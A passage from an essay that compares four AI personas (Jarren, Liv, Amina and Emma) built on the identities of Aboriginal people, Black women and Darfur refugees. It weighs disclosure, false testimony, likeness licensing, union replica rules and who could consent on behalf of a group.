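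The complaint about the team rests on a video of some of its members. As Rodgers notes in *Meet Emma, The Black Woman AI Persona*, the video can't establish who worked on the project. Rodgers asks what part Black women played in shaping Emma's personality, beyond the actress who licensed her likeness, which is a more useful question and one the company could answer.

Another critic, the actor Isaac W. Joseph, found it suspicious that Emma would not acknowledge having a Black woman's face. Goffney's limits may explain this, since they ruled out race, among other subjects. Both concerns are reasonable. Goffney doesn't want a machine with her face giving opinions about being Black, while Joseph sees a company using a Black woman's appearance without letting the character mention it.

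### Comparing the four characters

| | Jarren | Liv | Amina | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the character | A non-Indigenous man in New Zealand | Meta | Researchers and students working with United Nations University | Nuance Labs |
| Disclosure as AI | Labelled, but many followers thought he was real | Profile label and watermarks | Presented as an AI persona | Company says it always identifies her as AI |
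| Who was paid or asked | Subscribers pay the creator; he reports no Indigenous involvement | Meta named nobody whom it paid or consulted | Collaborators lent their faces; no reported approval from refugees | An actress licensed her face and voice and set limits |
| What the character claimed to know | Facts about wildlife | A Black family's life and traditions | Fleeing a war and living in a camp | Her own opinions, but not on race, religion or politics |

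All four makers disclosed the use of AI in some way, but people objected to all four characters. Disclosure answers the complaint that a character deceives its audience, although it does little good when followers overlook the label, as they did with Jarren's. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't profit from an imitation of Black women would still have reason to object after reading the label.

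The characters differed more in what they claimed to know. Liv and Amina described experiences that nobody had had, so users might come to believe false things about real people. Jarren mostly gave facts that viewers could look up, and Emma's makers kept her away from the subjects on which her apparent identity would matter most. Emma would have caused little offence if false testimony were the only problem. Freeman's objection was also about stereotypes, work and money, which a ban on characters claiming experience would not resolve.

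Faces and voices raise problems that written personas do not. A persona's face usually comes from a real person or looks as if it does. Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded the organisation Deadly Science, told NITV that he was troubled by AI images that resemble people who have died. Many Aboriginal communities restrict showing pictures of the dead, so even an accidental resemblance could cause distress. A chatbot can also avoid mentioning race in text, but a realistic human face nearly always suggests one. Nuance Labs had to choose some face, and giving every persona a white face to avoid criticism would create a different problem across the industry.

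The critics in these disputes are not a representative sample of their groups, because journalists look for people with strong opinions, and people who don't mind a character rarely write about it. Jarren's 200,000 followers aren't a representative sample either, since nobody knows how many of them are Aboriginal. In the Queer slang experiment, some participants felt mocked and others loved the slang, so a reporter could have quoted only one side, accurately, and still misled readers. Janke's and Freeman's arguments should be judged on the reasons they give, but we can't tell from the coverage what share of Aboriginal people or Black women agree with them.

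### Who could consent for a group

Goffney had every right to license her face and voice, and her licence fully answers the objection that Nuance Labs took them without permission. But she could give permission only for herself. If Emma makes employers think of Black women as witty assistants who are always available, that harms women who never agreed to the licence and received nothing from it. Goffney never claimed to speak for them, and her refusal to let Emma discuss race suggests that she didn't want to.

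The Swaddle's *An AI Rapper Perpetuated Racist Stereotypes, Showing How Tech Commodifies Culture* describes an earlier dispute of this kind, in 2022, over FN Meka, a virtual rapper who looked like a Black man. His makers said an anonymous Black man provided the voice. The activist group Industry Blackout still objected to racial slurs in the lyrics and to what it called gross stereotypes, and the record company dropped FN Meka.

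The critics' objections don't justify letting a group veto a member's contract. If Black actresses needed other Black women's approval to license their faces, they would have less control over their careers than white actresses do. The critics' strongest argument is about what the company does after licensing a face, including what personality it writes for the character, what work it sells, and who makes those decisions.

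Performers have a union that can negotiate for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sunny Hostin of 'The View' bets on AI clones* (2026) reports that under the latest contract of the American actors' union, studios must notify actors before using their voices to create a digital replica. To use the replica, a studio must get the actor's approval and pay the same as for performing in person. The union can agree to such terms because its members can vote out its leaders. But it represents them as performers, and the terms protect each actor's own likeness. It has no authority to approve an invented character on behalf of everyone who shares an actor's race.

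Refugees from Darfur have organisations too, and Albrecht recommends that refugee-led ones review and approve a character like Amina. They could change the character or direct its development, and would receive training to help them understand the system. This is the most developed proposal from any of the four makers, although the project put Amina online publicly without reporting any such approval. Someone at the workshop asked what would happen if the community disagreed. An organisation's approval would at least give unhappy refugees someone to complain to, though it would not settle the matter for those who had never joined.

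Jarren presents a different difficulty because there is no particular community to ask about him. There are hundreds of Aboriginal nations, and he belongs to none of them. As NITV points out, he has no nation, no elders and no family. If Mason had created a presenter from one nation, he could have approached its elders, who might have refused, asked for a share of the money or suggested a real ranger, but making the character vague avoided that conversation.

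Nobody can consent for all Black women, because no organisation represents them all and they disagree with one another. Strictly requiring group consent would therefore forbid every character like Emma. Nuance Labs could still pay a varied sample of Black women to talk with Emma, publish how many objected and why, and give some of them a say in changing her. Even if most of them approved, they could not waive the others' objections, but the company would know how many women it was offending and what they wanted it to change.
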